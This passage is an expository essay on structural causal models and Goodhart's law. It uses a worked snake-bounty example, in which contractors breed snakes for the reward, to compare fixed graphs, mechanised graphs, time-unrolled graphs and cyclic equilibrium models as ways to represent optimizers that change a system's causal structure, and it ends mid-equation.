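# Fixed Causal Graphs and Optimizers That Change the Causal Structure of the World

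## Causal graphs of proxies and four ways an optimizer can change them

A structural causal model describes a system as a list of variables, each with an equation that sets its value from other variables and chance. Researchers in statistics, economics and artificial intelligence use these models to predict the effects of acting on a system, which correlations in past data cannot show on their own. People who want something hard to measure, such as learning, often reward a proxy that is easier to measure, such as test scores, and they often end up with high scores and little learning. A causal model can explain many of these failures by showing that the action raised the proxy along a path that did not pass through the goal.

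Such an explanation starts from a set of variables and arrows that someone wrote down before the optimizer (the person, firm or program that maximizes the proxy) acted. A capable optimizer may then change the world in ways the model doesn't represent. It may create a new quantity, connect two previously unrelated things, change how an existing process runs, or make an effect feed back on its own cause. People disagree about what a causal model leaves out in these cases and whether a better model could include it.

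### A bounty on snakes

Suppose that a district office wants few wild snakes. Counting snakes in the scrub is slow and costly, so the office pays contractors B coins for each snake's head they hand in. The number of wild snakes at the end of the season, W, is the goal, and the number of heads, H, is the proxy. An official writes K for the number of wild snakes that the contractors hunt and kill, and sets down three equations:

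- K = 100B (each extra coin brings another 100 kills)
- H = K (every kill yields a head)
- W = 1000 − K (every kill leaves one snake fewer)

B has no causes inside the model because the office chooses it. At a bounty of 2, the equations give 200 heads and 800 wild snakes, which matches a survey at the end of the season.

Each equation stands for a mechanism, the real process that sets one variable's value. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a doctoral thesis on causality in decision-making and dynamical systems, Beretta (2026) reads such an equation as an assignment from right to left, so changing the variable on the left directly does not change those on the right. For example, killing snakes lowers W through the third equation, but releasing more snakes into the scrub would raise W without changing the number killed. Most models also give each variable a chance term, which here might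 represent the weather or a hunter's luck. The bounty equations omit these terms to keep the arithmetic short.

The causal graph is a diagram of the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it, in this case B → K, K → H and K → W. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, so K is the only parent of H. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) include an arrow from Y to X if a change in Y changes X for at least one setting of all the other variables. A graph is acyclic if no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Like most of the literature, Halpern and colleagues consider only acyclic models, where the equations have exactly one solution for any values of the chance terms. Solving the equations in the order of the arrows, here B, then K, then H and W, gives that solution.

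An intervention is a change from outside that replaces one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which cuts every arrow into that variable. The textbook notation is do(H = 900). A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different one that still uses at least one of the old inputs. If a clerk adds 50 invented heads to the ledger every season, H = K becomes H = K + 50 and the arrow from K remains.

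Both kinds rest on modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Without it, the official could not forecast the effects of a bounty that the office has never paid. Raising B from 2 to 5 changes one number at the top of the graph and leaves the three equations unchanged, so the forecast is 500 heads and 500 wild snakes.

### Proxy failures on a given graph

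The formal account of how such forecasts go wrong begins with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. First, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Second, pushing the proxy to extremes can take a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal never held. Third, an agent with goals of its own can exploit the proxy. Fourth, in the causal mechanism, the regulator (the paper's term for whoever uses the metric for control) breaks the relationship by intervening.

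They draw three graphs for the causal case. In the first, the goal and the metric share a cause, and the regulator acts on that cause. Their example is a teacher who drills general test-taking skills when two tests are correlated. Drilling changes how the skill varies, so scores on one test predict scores on the other less well, and further drilling may help less than the first round did. In the second, the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable, which the regulator sets. An example would be a drug that lowers a fever, and with it the thermometer reading, while the infection continues. The third and simplest graph is metric manipulation, where the regulator sets only the metric.

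The snake example can also illustrate the last of these. Suppose the bounty is 2 and the clerk writes 900 in the ledger whatever the contractors bring. This is the hard intervention do(H = 900), and W stays at 800. An official who relied on the old pattern, W = 1000 − H, would expect 100 wild snakes. This is a causal Goodhart failure, in which optimizing the proxy fails to promote the goal because the action does not affect the goal as one would expect from the observed correlation. The correlation held as long as every head came through K.

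The official's graph is adequate for this failure. It has an arrow from K to W and none from H to W, so anyone who consulted it would know that forging heads doesn't kill snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant's three diagrams are also adequate for it, and all their nodes and arrows are in place before the regulator acts. In one example in their text, they go beyond the diagrams, noting that builders who choose sites with a model of wind speed can put up so many windmills in one area that the windmills alter the wind, and the earlier relationship no longer holds.

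Later formal work still treats the causal graph as given. In 2025, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presented an account, developed at the research organization Convergence Analysis, that starts from an acyclic diagram in which an intervention variable affects a target and the target affects a measure. The account attributes every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about the diagram's arrows, equations or chance terms. The agent may have learned the diagram wrongly, the world may have changed between learning and acting, or the agent's own action may have worked through "invisible side channels" that the diagram omits, which Mateusz calls a non-interference failure. He holds that even in this last case the diagram was wrong from the start and has not strictly changed, because nobody can change a causal diagram by intervening on its nodes.

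Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a workshop paper from the same year, that a learner ignoring causal structure will make the proxy and goal diverge. They study three structures (a confounder, a "mirror" version of it and a cascade), each with a goal, a proxy, the covariates the model learns from and, where applicable, hidden variables. Here too, the analyst specifies the structures in advance.

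### The contractors start breeding

Now let the office raise the bounty. Above 3 coins a head, the contractors find that it pays to breed snakes. They breed F = 400(B − 3) of them, hand in half as heads and lose the other half, which escape into the scrub. At 3 coins or less F is zero. The equations for heads and wild snakes become:

- H = K + F/2
- W = 1000 − K + F/2

At a bounty of 5, the contractors kill 500 wild snakes as before and breed 800. The office receives 900 heads, far more than it forecast, and 900 snakes live in the scrub.

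| Bounty B | Forecast heads H | Forecast wild snakes W | Snakes bred F | Actual heads H | Actual wild snakes W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The office does best to stop at 3 coins. At 6 coins, there are as many wild snakes as there would be with no bounty, and the office pays out 7,200 coins. The relationship between proxy and goal also changes sign. Up to 300 heads, each additional head means one fewer wild snake. Beyond that, W = 600 + H/3, so every three additional heads go with one more wild snake. The official could not have foreseen this from the early returns, because data from any number of seasons at 3 coins or less would fit both sets of equations equally well.

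The scenario comes from the "cobra effect", a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and local people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call the episode "supposed". *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archival report by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, traces the breeding claim to an 1873 newspaper item about the bounty in Madras, whose writer doubted the claim. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the same government that breeding for the reward was highly improbable. It thought the rumour had probably started with people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation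 or a prosecution. The group is not neutral, since it wants the term "cobra effect" retired, but the documents it quotes are specific and consistently give reason to doubt the story. The bounty equations do not depend on whether the story is true.

Halpern and colleagues turn the anecdote into two structural models. In the true one, the snake population equals 1 minus hunting plus twice breeding, where hunting and breeding are each 0 or 1 and the bounty switches on both. The governor's model omits breeding, so he expects the bounty to reduce the population from 1 to 0. When it rises to 2 instead, he has to revise his beliefs. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, their "normal cobra effect", in similar terms. The regulator's incentive adds the metric to the agent's goals, and the agent then finds some cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant in the structure the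 regulator initially considered". Their diagram shows this cause as a node with an arrow to the metric, so it is complete from the analyst's side even though the regulator's knowledge was not.

### What a standard intervention cannot add

Under the usual definitions, breeding is not an intervention on the official's model. Beretta defines an intervention as replacing mechanisms with new ones whose parents form a subset of the old parents. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022), a paper on how detailed causal models relate to coarser ones, likewise requires the new equation to depend at most on the variable's existing parents, so that no new causal dependencies form. Halpern and colleagues, who work with hard interventions, describe the resulting model as "over the same set of variables, and consistent with the same causal graph".

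Under these rules, an intervention can cut an arrow or change an equation, but it cannot add an arrow or a variable. The true equation H = K + F/2 breaks both restrictions, since K is H's only parent in the graph and F is not one of the graph's variables.

Some definitions of intervention are broader. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) lets interventions add arrows as well as remove them, although its soft interventions keep a variable's parents unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining the inner workings of neural networks, defines "interventionals", in which a new mechanism may depend on the original mechanisms. It calls the unrestricted class "unruly" because nothing guarantees that such a change isolates a natural component of the system. Mateusz also mentions in a footnote that an intervention might add new dependencies, but sets the possibility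 aside.

The wider definitions let the official add a new arrow, but only once he knows which arrow he needs. The modeler also still has to impose the intervention from outside the model, which misdescribes the contractors, who bred snakes because the bounty rose. If the official records their breeding as an outside shock, he loses the fact that B caused it and can't forecast what a bounty of 4 or 6 would do.

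Modularity also fails. The office changed only B, so under the official's model the equations for H and W should still have held. Both stopped holding, though nobody had set out to replace either.

### Four kinds of structural change

Breeding combines several changes, which we can distinguish by asking how the official might repair his model after the bad season at 5 coins.

The smallest repair changes a mechanism and leaves the graph as it was. Because K = 100B, the official can express the effect of breeding through K alone. Above 300 kills he writes H = 3K − 600 and W = 400 + K, and below that he keeps the old equations. Each variable has the same parent as before, so even the strict rule permits the change, and the new equations match the results at every bounty. But in these equations, hunting causes the extra snakes. If the office bans hunting but keeps paying 5 coins a head, the repaired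 model predicts no heads and 1,000 wild snakes. In reality, the contractors still breed 800 snakes and hand in 400, and the wild population rises to 1,400.

A better repair adds arrows from B directly to H and W. For bounties above 3, the equations are H = K + 200(B − 3) and W = 1000 − K + 200(B − 3). This version gives the correct result for the hunting ban, but it has no node for the farms, so the official cannot use it to work out what would happen if the police closed them. For that he needs a new variable, F, with an arrow from B and arrows to H and W. Setting F to zero at a bounty of 5 then gives 500 heads and 500 wild snakes, the result the office had hoped for.

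| Repaired model, at B = 5 | No further action | Ban on hunting (K = 0) | Farms closed (F = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mechanisms only | H = 900, W = 900 | H = 0, W = 1,000 (wrong) | no way to express it |
| New arrows from B | H = 900, W = 900 | H = 400, W = 1,400 | no way to express it |
| New variable F | H = 900, W = 900 | H = 400, W = 1,400 | H = 500, W = 500 |

All three versions make the same predictions about everything the office has seen so far, but different ones about actions it has not yet tried. The choice between them matters because the purpose of a causal model is to predict the effects of untried actions.

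A mechanism can sometimes change without the graph needing a new arrow. If the contractors cut each head in two and pass off both halves as whole heads, H = K becomes H = 2K. The graph stays the same, and the new equation fully describes the change. Arrows can also disappear. If the contractors gave up hunting for good and lived off their farms, K would stay at zero whatever the office paid, and the arrow from B to K would be gone. A hard intervention on K can represent this case.

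The last kind of change is a closed loop. So far the office has set B freely. If it starts to raise the bounty whenever a survey finds more wild snakes, the graph gains an arrow from W to B. A chain of causes then runs from the bounty through the farms and the scrub back to the bounty, so the equations can no longer be solved in order from cause to effect.

Four views differ on whether and how the official could have put any of this into a causal model before the contractors acted. On the first, he needed only a larger fixed graph that included F from the start, with its value at zero. The second uses cyclic models, evaluated at the point where the loop settles, and the third lets the graph itself vary. On the fourth, even a very long list of variables written in advance can't be complete, because breeding was only one of the things the contractors might have thought of.

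## First view: a large enough fixed graph can describe the changes

On the first view, the contractors did not change the causal structure of the district. They could always have bred snakes, and breeding would always have led to more heads and more escapes. The official left breeding out of his graph. In the full graph, the bad season at 5 coins is an ordinary consequence of a larger value for B.

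The whole graph has five variables and six arrows: the official's original three, one from B to F, and one from F to each of H and W. It uses the equations that describe the breeding, with F = 400(B − 3) above 3 coins, H = K + F/2 and W = 1000 − K + F/2. At a bounty of 5 coins, they predict the 900 heads and 900 wild snakes that the office found, and at 2 coins they give the same results as the official's first model. The office changed only B and all the equations still held, so modularity holds in this graph, although it failed in the smaller one.

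Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's test for an arrow supports this reading, because it requires only a difference in at least one setting of the other variables. The arrow from F to H therefore exists even at a bounty of 2, when there are no snakes on farms, and breeding made use of this existing arrow.

Can a modeler do the same for every kind of structural change? Defenders of the view have three devices for it.

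### Switches for arrows

A switch is a variable with the value 0 or 1 that determines whether an arrow has any effect. Suppose the clerk might not accept heads from farms. The official writes H = K + S × F/2, where S is 1 if the clerk accepts them and 0 if he refuses. The arrow from F to H is in the graph either way, but F has no effect on H while S is 0.

The same method covers changed mechanisms. If a variable follows one equation at first and may later follow another, the modeler multiplies the first by (1 − S) and the second by S, adds the results, and draws arrows into the variable from S and from everything that either equation uses. For the contractors who cut heads in two, this gives H = (1 − S)K + S × 2K. A change in the value of S can therefore represent gaining an arrow, losing one, or changing an equation.

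A switch can also have causes. If the contractors start cutting heads only when the bounty passes some level, the official draws an arrow from B to S. He no longer has to impose the change from outside the model, which was the problem with treating breeding as an intervention.

### Mechanism nodes and the mouse

A mechanism node acts like a switch with any number of positions, because its value determines which equation another variable currently follows. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) used such nodes to combine causal models with game theory. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adapted them to work out which parts of a system are agents. Both papers divide variables into object-level variables, which are ordinary ones such as heads and wild snakes, and mechanism variables. Each object-level variable has one mechanism variable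 as a parent. In the short definition from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the value of that parent sets the variable's probability distribution given its object-level parents.

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* has a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The payoff (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level graph is D → X → U.

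A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If someone changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. In general, going right succeeds with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), so it is the better choice whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q at the same time doesn't change the mouse's choice.

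The object-level graph is the same before and after the cheese moves, although the mouse behaves differently. In the mechanised graph, p and q are values of the mechanism nodes for X and U. Both nodes have arrows to the mechanism node for D, which holds the mouse's decision rule, so changing p or q can change that rule.

It matters that the mouse knows about the intervention. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions by when they occur. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their decision rules, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, so the agents keep their old rules even if those rules no longer work well. In a mechanised model, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node and a post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable. When trials are repeated, a mechanism intervention applies in every trial, so the mouse can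 learn about it, while an object-level intervention changes a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

Suppose the snake office goes on paying 5 coins but trains the clerk to recognize farm heads and refuse them, so that H = K. If the office announces the policy before the season, breeding earns nothing, F falls to zero, and the season ends with 500 heads and 500 wild snakes. If the contractors learn of it only when they arrive with their heads, they have already bred 800 snakes and let 400 escape. The office still gets 500 heads, but there are 900 snakes in the scrub, even though the new equation for H is the same in both cases. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to interventions that only some of the agents can see, which would cover a case where one contractor hears about the policy early from a friend in the office.

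Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to define agents. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A firm qualifies because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is a borderline case. It would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that produced it.

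To apply the definition, an experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. Doing this with mechanism nodes shows which decision rules depend on which facts about the world. The experimenter can also set a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its object-level parents, which effectively removes the arrows from those parents. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

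The second layer can show influence that an ordinary graph omits. Everitt and colleagues had earlier analyzed a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded from its graph that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that developers commonly fit such user models to past clicks. If people began to react differently to what the system shows them, the fitted model would change, and so would the system's policy. In the mechanised graph, a chain of arrows runs from the way users form opinions, through the way the model predicts clicks, to the system's decision rule. The safety conclusion depended on which kind of user model the designers had in mind, which the original graph did not specify.

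### Looking for what stays the same

Economists reached a version of the first view after Robert Lucas criticized the statistical models that governments used to compare policies in 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique* describes an economist who estimates a function, with a fixed list of parameters, for how the economy responds to outside forces and random shocks. The economist can then compare policies easily, as long as the function and its parameters stay stable when the policy changes. Lucas argued that they don't, because both come from the decision rules of people who take the policy into account. His followers responded by modeling the tastes, technology and starting resources that underlie those rules.

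The official can follow this advice by asking what produces the behavior that his equation F = 400(B − 3) describes. Suppose that rearing F snakes costs the contractors 1.5F + F²/1600 coins. Half of the snakes escape and the rest end up as heads, so F snakes earn BF/2. The contractors make the most profit when one more snake earns exactly what it costs, which means B/2 = 1.5 + F/800. Solving for F gives F = 400(B − 3). Breeding starts at 3 coins because each snake costs at least 1.5 coins and only half become heads, so each head costs at least 3.

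If the contractors buy cages that no snake can escape, each additional snake earns B instead of B/2. The rule becomes F = 800(B − 1.5), so breeding pays at any bounty above 1.5 coins. At a bounty of 2 coins, an official who kept the old rule would expect no farms, but one who had modeled the rearing costs would expect 400 bred snakes.

The advice works only if the deeper quantities don't change when the policy does. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on an economics blog, applies the critique to Lucas's own school and calls it "mind-boggling" that his followers believed their models immune. Contractors who expect the bounty to last for years, for example, may learn to raise snakes more cheaply, and then the formula for rearing costs also depends on the policy. The official would then need a still deeper model, and he has no general way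 to tell when a model is deep enough.

### Loops unrolled in time

The third device removes closed loops, which switches and mechanism nodes don't do, by giving each variable one copy for every point in time. Suppose the office sets each season's bounty at one coin for every 200 wild snakes in the previous survey. The graph has a loop from B through K and F to W and back to B if each variable has only one node. Giving each variable a separate node for each season removes the loop, because the first season's survey determines the second season's bounty and nothing in the second season affects the first.

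If the scrub returns to 1,000 snakes before each season, the same equations apply every time. Starting from 5 coins, they give:

| Season | Bounty B | Snakes bred F | Heads H | Wild snakes W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 600 | 750 | 850 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 500 | 675 | 825 |

The bounty gradually falls towards 4 coins, an equilibrium that a cyclic model would give directly. The unrolled graph also describes the seasons leading up to it.

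In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, the materials scientist Kalinin (2026) argues that causal loops among variables at a single instant appear only because a model leaves out time. For example, a thermostat takes a moment to switch on a heater, and the heater takes time to warm the room. If every arrow points from an earlier state to a later one, no chain of arrows can return to its start. Kalinin limits the claim to physical systems in which influences take time to spread and the equations of motion have well-behaved solutions. He accepts cyclic models at coarser levels of description, and he treats relations with no direction, such as the gas law, separately.

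He also reports an argument by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop structural causal models. A critic had claimed that these models could not represent the balance of supply and demand. Pearl answered that a modeler can use a deeper level of equations and derive the balance from them. The same answer can be given for any structural change, so it is about the most general statement of the first view.

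Unrolling in time also shows where arrows between mechanism nodes come from. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues consider an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and the reward it received in the first. They remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merge the two copies of each mechanism node. The resulting graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the algorithm's policy, and this arrow summarizes the algorithm's learning over time.

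Researchers who use time copies in practice tend to repeat the same template at every step. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, model an agent by running the same causal decision model at each step, which lets them represent how the agent forms its memories. Aglietti, González and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Bayesian Optimization*, look for the best sequence of interventions on a system that changes over time, such as how to lower unemployment by acting on inflation or growth. They let the arrows between steps in their graph vary, but assume that every step has the same variables with the same arrows among them. An official who used their method would have to include farms in the first season, with a value of zero, to have them available in the third.

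### The price of the larger graph

The redrawn bounty graph gives the right answer because someone thought to include F. None of the three devices could have supplied it. A switch turns an arrow on or off between two variables that the modeler has already listed. A mechanism node can remove or change a parent's effect on a variable, but it cannot add a new parent. Time copies only repeat what is already in the graph.

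Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms find the arrows for a given set of variables but don't determine which variables to include. They advise modelers to pick variables that matter in themselves or that an agent could use as a means of influence, and to be clear about how to measure and set each one. Farms fit that description, but the advice helps only an official who has already thought of them. A missing variable can also distort the rest of the model, because if a decision is absent from the graph, their procedure labels its effects as decisions instead. Without F, it would treat the number of heads as something the contractors choose directly.

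The graph also becomes large. Ten seasons of the bounty graph take 50 nodes and 69 arrows before the official adds any switches. Five variables have 20 possible arrows between them, and a switch on each arrow gives 2²⁰ settings, or just over a million. Most of these settings have never occurred, so the official has no data on them.

A modeler can write down a fixed graph that fits any finished story, so in that sense structural change never forces anyone to give up fixed graphs. But the first view is much harder to defend before the event, and the official needed the graph before he raised the bounty.

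### Changing one mechanism at a time

Even a complete list of variables is of limited use if the mechanisms can't change separately. To predict what closing the farms would do, the official replaces the equation for F and keeps the others. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that real systems often can't be changed one mechanism at a time.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, describes a toaster in which a lever moves the rack that holds the bread, and the same movement breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it moves exactly as the lever does, and the design allows no separate cause that would move the rack alone. Yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. Cartwright adds that if causation required a separate way to change every effect, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse, and it is hard to see why that should be so.

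Cartwright denies that the bolts are the separate handle, even though removing them would free the rack. In her view, they are part of what makes the device a toaster of this design, and so part of why its causal laws hold, rather than another cause operating under those laws. She has a similar doubt about switches that are normally off, because such a switch isn't guaranteed to have a probability distribution, let alone one that is independent of all the other switches.

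Nancy Cartwright's 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* adds the example of a carburetor. The shape of the carburetor's chamber determines several of the equations for the flow of gas and air, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one equation changes others too.

The bounty equations have the same feature. The term F/2 appears in both H = K + F/2 and W = 1000 − K + F/2 because half of the bred snakes escape. If the contractors keep a share s of the bred snakes, the equations are H = K + sF and W = 1000 − K + (1 − s)F. Better cages raise s, which raises the coefficient of F in the first equation and lowers it in the second.

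Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that Cartwright has misread what replacing an equation means. It is an operation on symbols and does not depend on what engineers can do. No law could make everyone stop smoking, but researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and often work it out from feasible experiments. He also distinguishes overruling an equation from changing its parameters. Two falling objects both accelerate at g. Nobody can alter gravity for just one of them, but anyone can catch one, which sets its acceleration to zero and leaves the other falling. In the carburetor, a flow regulator on one tube would fix the flow there without reshaping the chamber. Pearl writes that he has yet to see an economic system that is not modular in this sense.

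In the bounty case, Pearl's reply works for some changes. For example, a clerk who writes 900 in the ledger overrides the equation for H without changing the cages. For changes to the cages, a defender of the first view can make s a variable with arrows to both H and W, so that one change in the world again corresponds to one change in the model. Cartwright might object that this mistakes part of the design for a cause. But she also advises asking whether a factor serves the purpose at hand, and s serves the purpose of an office that can order new cages.

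The reply is weaker where people respond to the modeler's interventions. Catching one falling object doesn't change the path of the one beside it, but the contractors stop breeding when the office announces that the clerk will refuse farm heads. Changing the equation for H therefore changes the rule for F, so the two mechanisms depend on each other.

Mechanised models therefore do not assume that mechanisms are fully independent. Under the usual independence principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. This principle fits the way air temperature depends on altitude, which follows the same physical law in every country. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to such a rule. They instead make a weaker assumption, roughly that only decisions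 adapt for the sake of their consequences. They also allow loops among the mechanism nodes, so a fixed graph with these nodes is not always acyclic. Hammond and colleagues explain that such loops arise when two agents each choose a best response to the other, and that the equations may then have several solutions.

The second layer still needs something stable. The mouse's decision rule changes with p and q, but in the model the mouse always picks the side with the better chance of cheese. The model also has the contractors always maximize the profit of a single season. If a higher bounty led them to plan several years ahead, the way they choose their rule would change too, and the official would need a third layer of nodes to describe that change.

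## Second view: feedback calls for cyclic graphs read at equilibrium

Supporters of the second view keep one node per variable instead of copying each variable every season. They draw an arrow from W back to B when the office sets the bounty from the latest survey, and they read the graph as describing the loop at equilibrium.

The office sets the bounty at one coin for every 200 wild snakes, so B = W/200. If the contractors only hunt, W = 1000 − 100B. Substituting the first equation into the second gives W = 1000 − W/2, so W is about 667 and the bounty is about 3.3 coins.

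At that bounty, contractors who know how to breed snakes will do so. Above 3 coins, each extra coin removes 100 wild snakes through hunting and adds 200 through escapes, so W = 400 + 100B. Under the office's rule, this becomes W = 400 + W/2, which gives 800 wild snakes and a bounty of 4 coins. The season-by-season calculation was approaching these values.

Breeding changes the loop's feedback from negative to positive and also moves its equilibrium. When the contractors only hunt, a higher bounty leads to fewer snakes and so to a lower bounty next time. When they also breed snakes, a higher bounty leads to more snakes and a still higher bounty. The arrow from W to B is the same in both cases, but the official gets the right answer only if his graph also contains F; a cyclic model of hunting alone predicts 667.

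### When the equations have exactly one solution

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory. It defines a structural causal model in nearly the usual way but allows cycles, and it distinguishes the model from its solutions. A solution is a set of values for the variables that satisfies all the equations at once. If the model includes chance terms, the values are random and the equations must hold with probability one.

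Unlike an acyclic model, a cyclic one may have no solution or many. Bongers and colleagues illustrate this with two variables. The equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ hold whenever the two variables are equal. If the first equation is x₁ = x₂ + 1 instead, there is no solution.

A model is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the chance terms. It then makes a single prediction about the undisturbed system. The official also wants to predict the effects of interventions, though, and an intervention can destroy unique solvability. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give a small example:

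- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

These equations have one solution, with x₂ = e₂ + e₃. If an intervention sets x₃ to 1, the first two equations together require e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero when the chance terms follow a normal distribution. The intervention removes the arrow from x₁ to x₃, which had been cancelling the feedback between x₁ and x₂. A second intervention that sets x₂ to 1 makes the model solvable again.

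The same thing happens in the bounty loop if the office bans hunting while keeping the rule B = W/200. Before the ban, the model with breeding has one solution, at 800 wild snakes. With K = 0, escapes still add snakes but hunting no longer removes any, so W = 400 + 200B when the bounty is above 3 coins. Substituting the office's rule gives W = 400 + W, which has no solution. A bounty of 3 coins or less doesn't work either, because it would result in 1,000 wild snakes, for which the rule requires 5 coins. The number of wild snakes therefore rises by 400 each season. When the office held the bounty at 5 coins, the same ban led to 1,400 snakes and no further growth.

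Bongers and colleagues give a condition that a modeler can check before intervening. If the equations that the intervention leaves unchanged have exactly one solution for every value of the variables it fixes, the changed model is uniquely solvable. They call a model simple if this condition holds for every subset of its variables. Simple models keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic ones. Every hard intervention yields one prediction, and a modeler can remove variables without changing what the model predicts about the rest.

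The bounty loop with breeding is not simple, because the equations for B, F and W have no joint solution when K is zero. When a model is not simple, its arrows can fail to show which variables an intervention affects. Bongers and colleagues describe a cyclic model in which intervening on one variable changes another, although no chain of arrows leads from the first to the second.

### Linear loops

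If all the equations are linear, together they take the form x = Ax + e, where x is the list of variables and e is the list of constants and chance terms. Each entry of the matrix A is the direct effect of one variable on another. (Many papers call this matrix B, but here B is the bounty.) If the determinant of I − A is not zero, where I is the identity matrix, the equations have exactly one solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹e.

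Every loop in the bounty graph passes through B, so this determinant is one minus the sum of the loops' products, where each loop's product comes from multiplying the coefficients around it. With B = W/200, the loop through hunting has the product (1/200) × 100 × (−1) = −½, so the determinant is 1.5 if the contractors only hunt. The loop through the farms has the product (1/200) × 400 × ½ = 1, so the determinant is 1 − (−½ + 1) = ½ when both loops run. The hunting ban leaves only the loop through the farms, which reduces the determinant to 1 − 1 = 0.

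The inverse matrix adds up the effects of every pass around the loops. Suppose the scrub starts each season with 1,030 snakes instead of 1,000. If the contractors only hunt, the 30 extra snakes raise the bounty enough to remove 15. Those 15 missing snakes lower the bounty enough to spare 7.5, and so on. The total effect is 30 − 15 + 7.5 − …, or 20 snakes. If the contractors also breed snakes, every term is positive and the total is 60.

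This sum converges only if the effects shrink with each trip around the loop. The formula (I − A)⁻¹e requires only that I − A have a nonzero determinant. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026), which combines cyclic causal models with game theory, points out that this can hold even when the spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is 1 or more, so the effects don't die out. In one example, the players' successive responses diverge, but Dadgostari and Nazemi still accept the equilibrium as valid because it is the only solution to the equations.

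Dadgostari and Nazemi also widen the range of interventions. A modeler can change the players' payoffs, the set of players, or the rule that picks one equilibrium when there are several, and then solve the equations again. The arrival of a new contractor would count as an intervention, though the modeler still has to specify who the new player is and what that player can do.

### Reading independence off a graph with loops

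Researchers also use causal graphs to learn from data, and loops make this harder. In an acyclic graph, a rule called d-separation shows which variables must be independent once the values of certain others are known. Two variables are independent given the known ones if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path that passes through it, unless the path's two arrows meet head to head there. A variable where they do meet head to head blocks the path unless it is known or is a cause of a known variable.

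In the chain B → K → W, for example, the bounty gives no further information about wild snakes to someone who already knows the number of kills. Researchers also use the rule in reverse, testing for independence in data and rejecting graphs that do not fit.

Bongers and colleagues present a cyclic model, which Peter Spirtes had used earlier, where the rule fails:

- x₁ = e₁
- x₂ = e₂
- x₃ = x₁x₄ + e₃
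- x₄ = x₂x₃ + e₄

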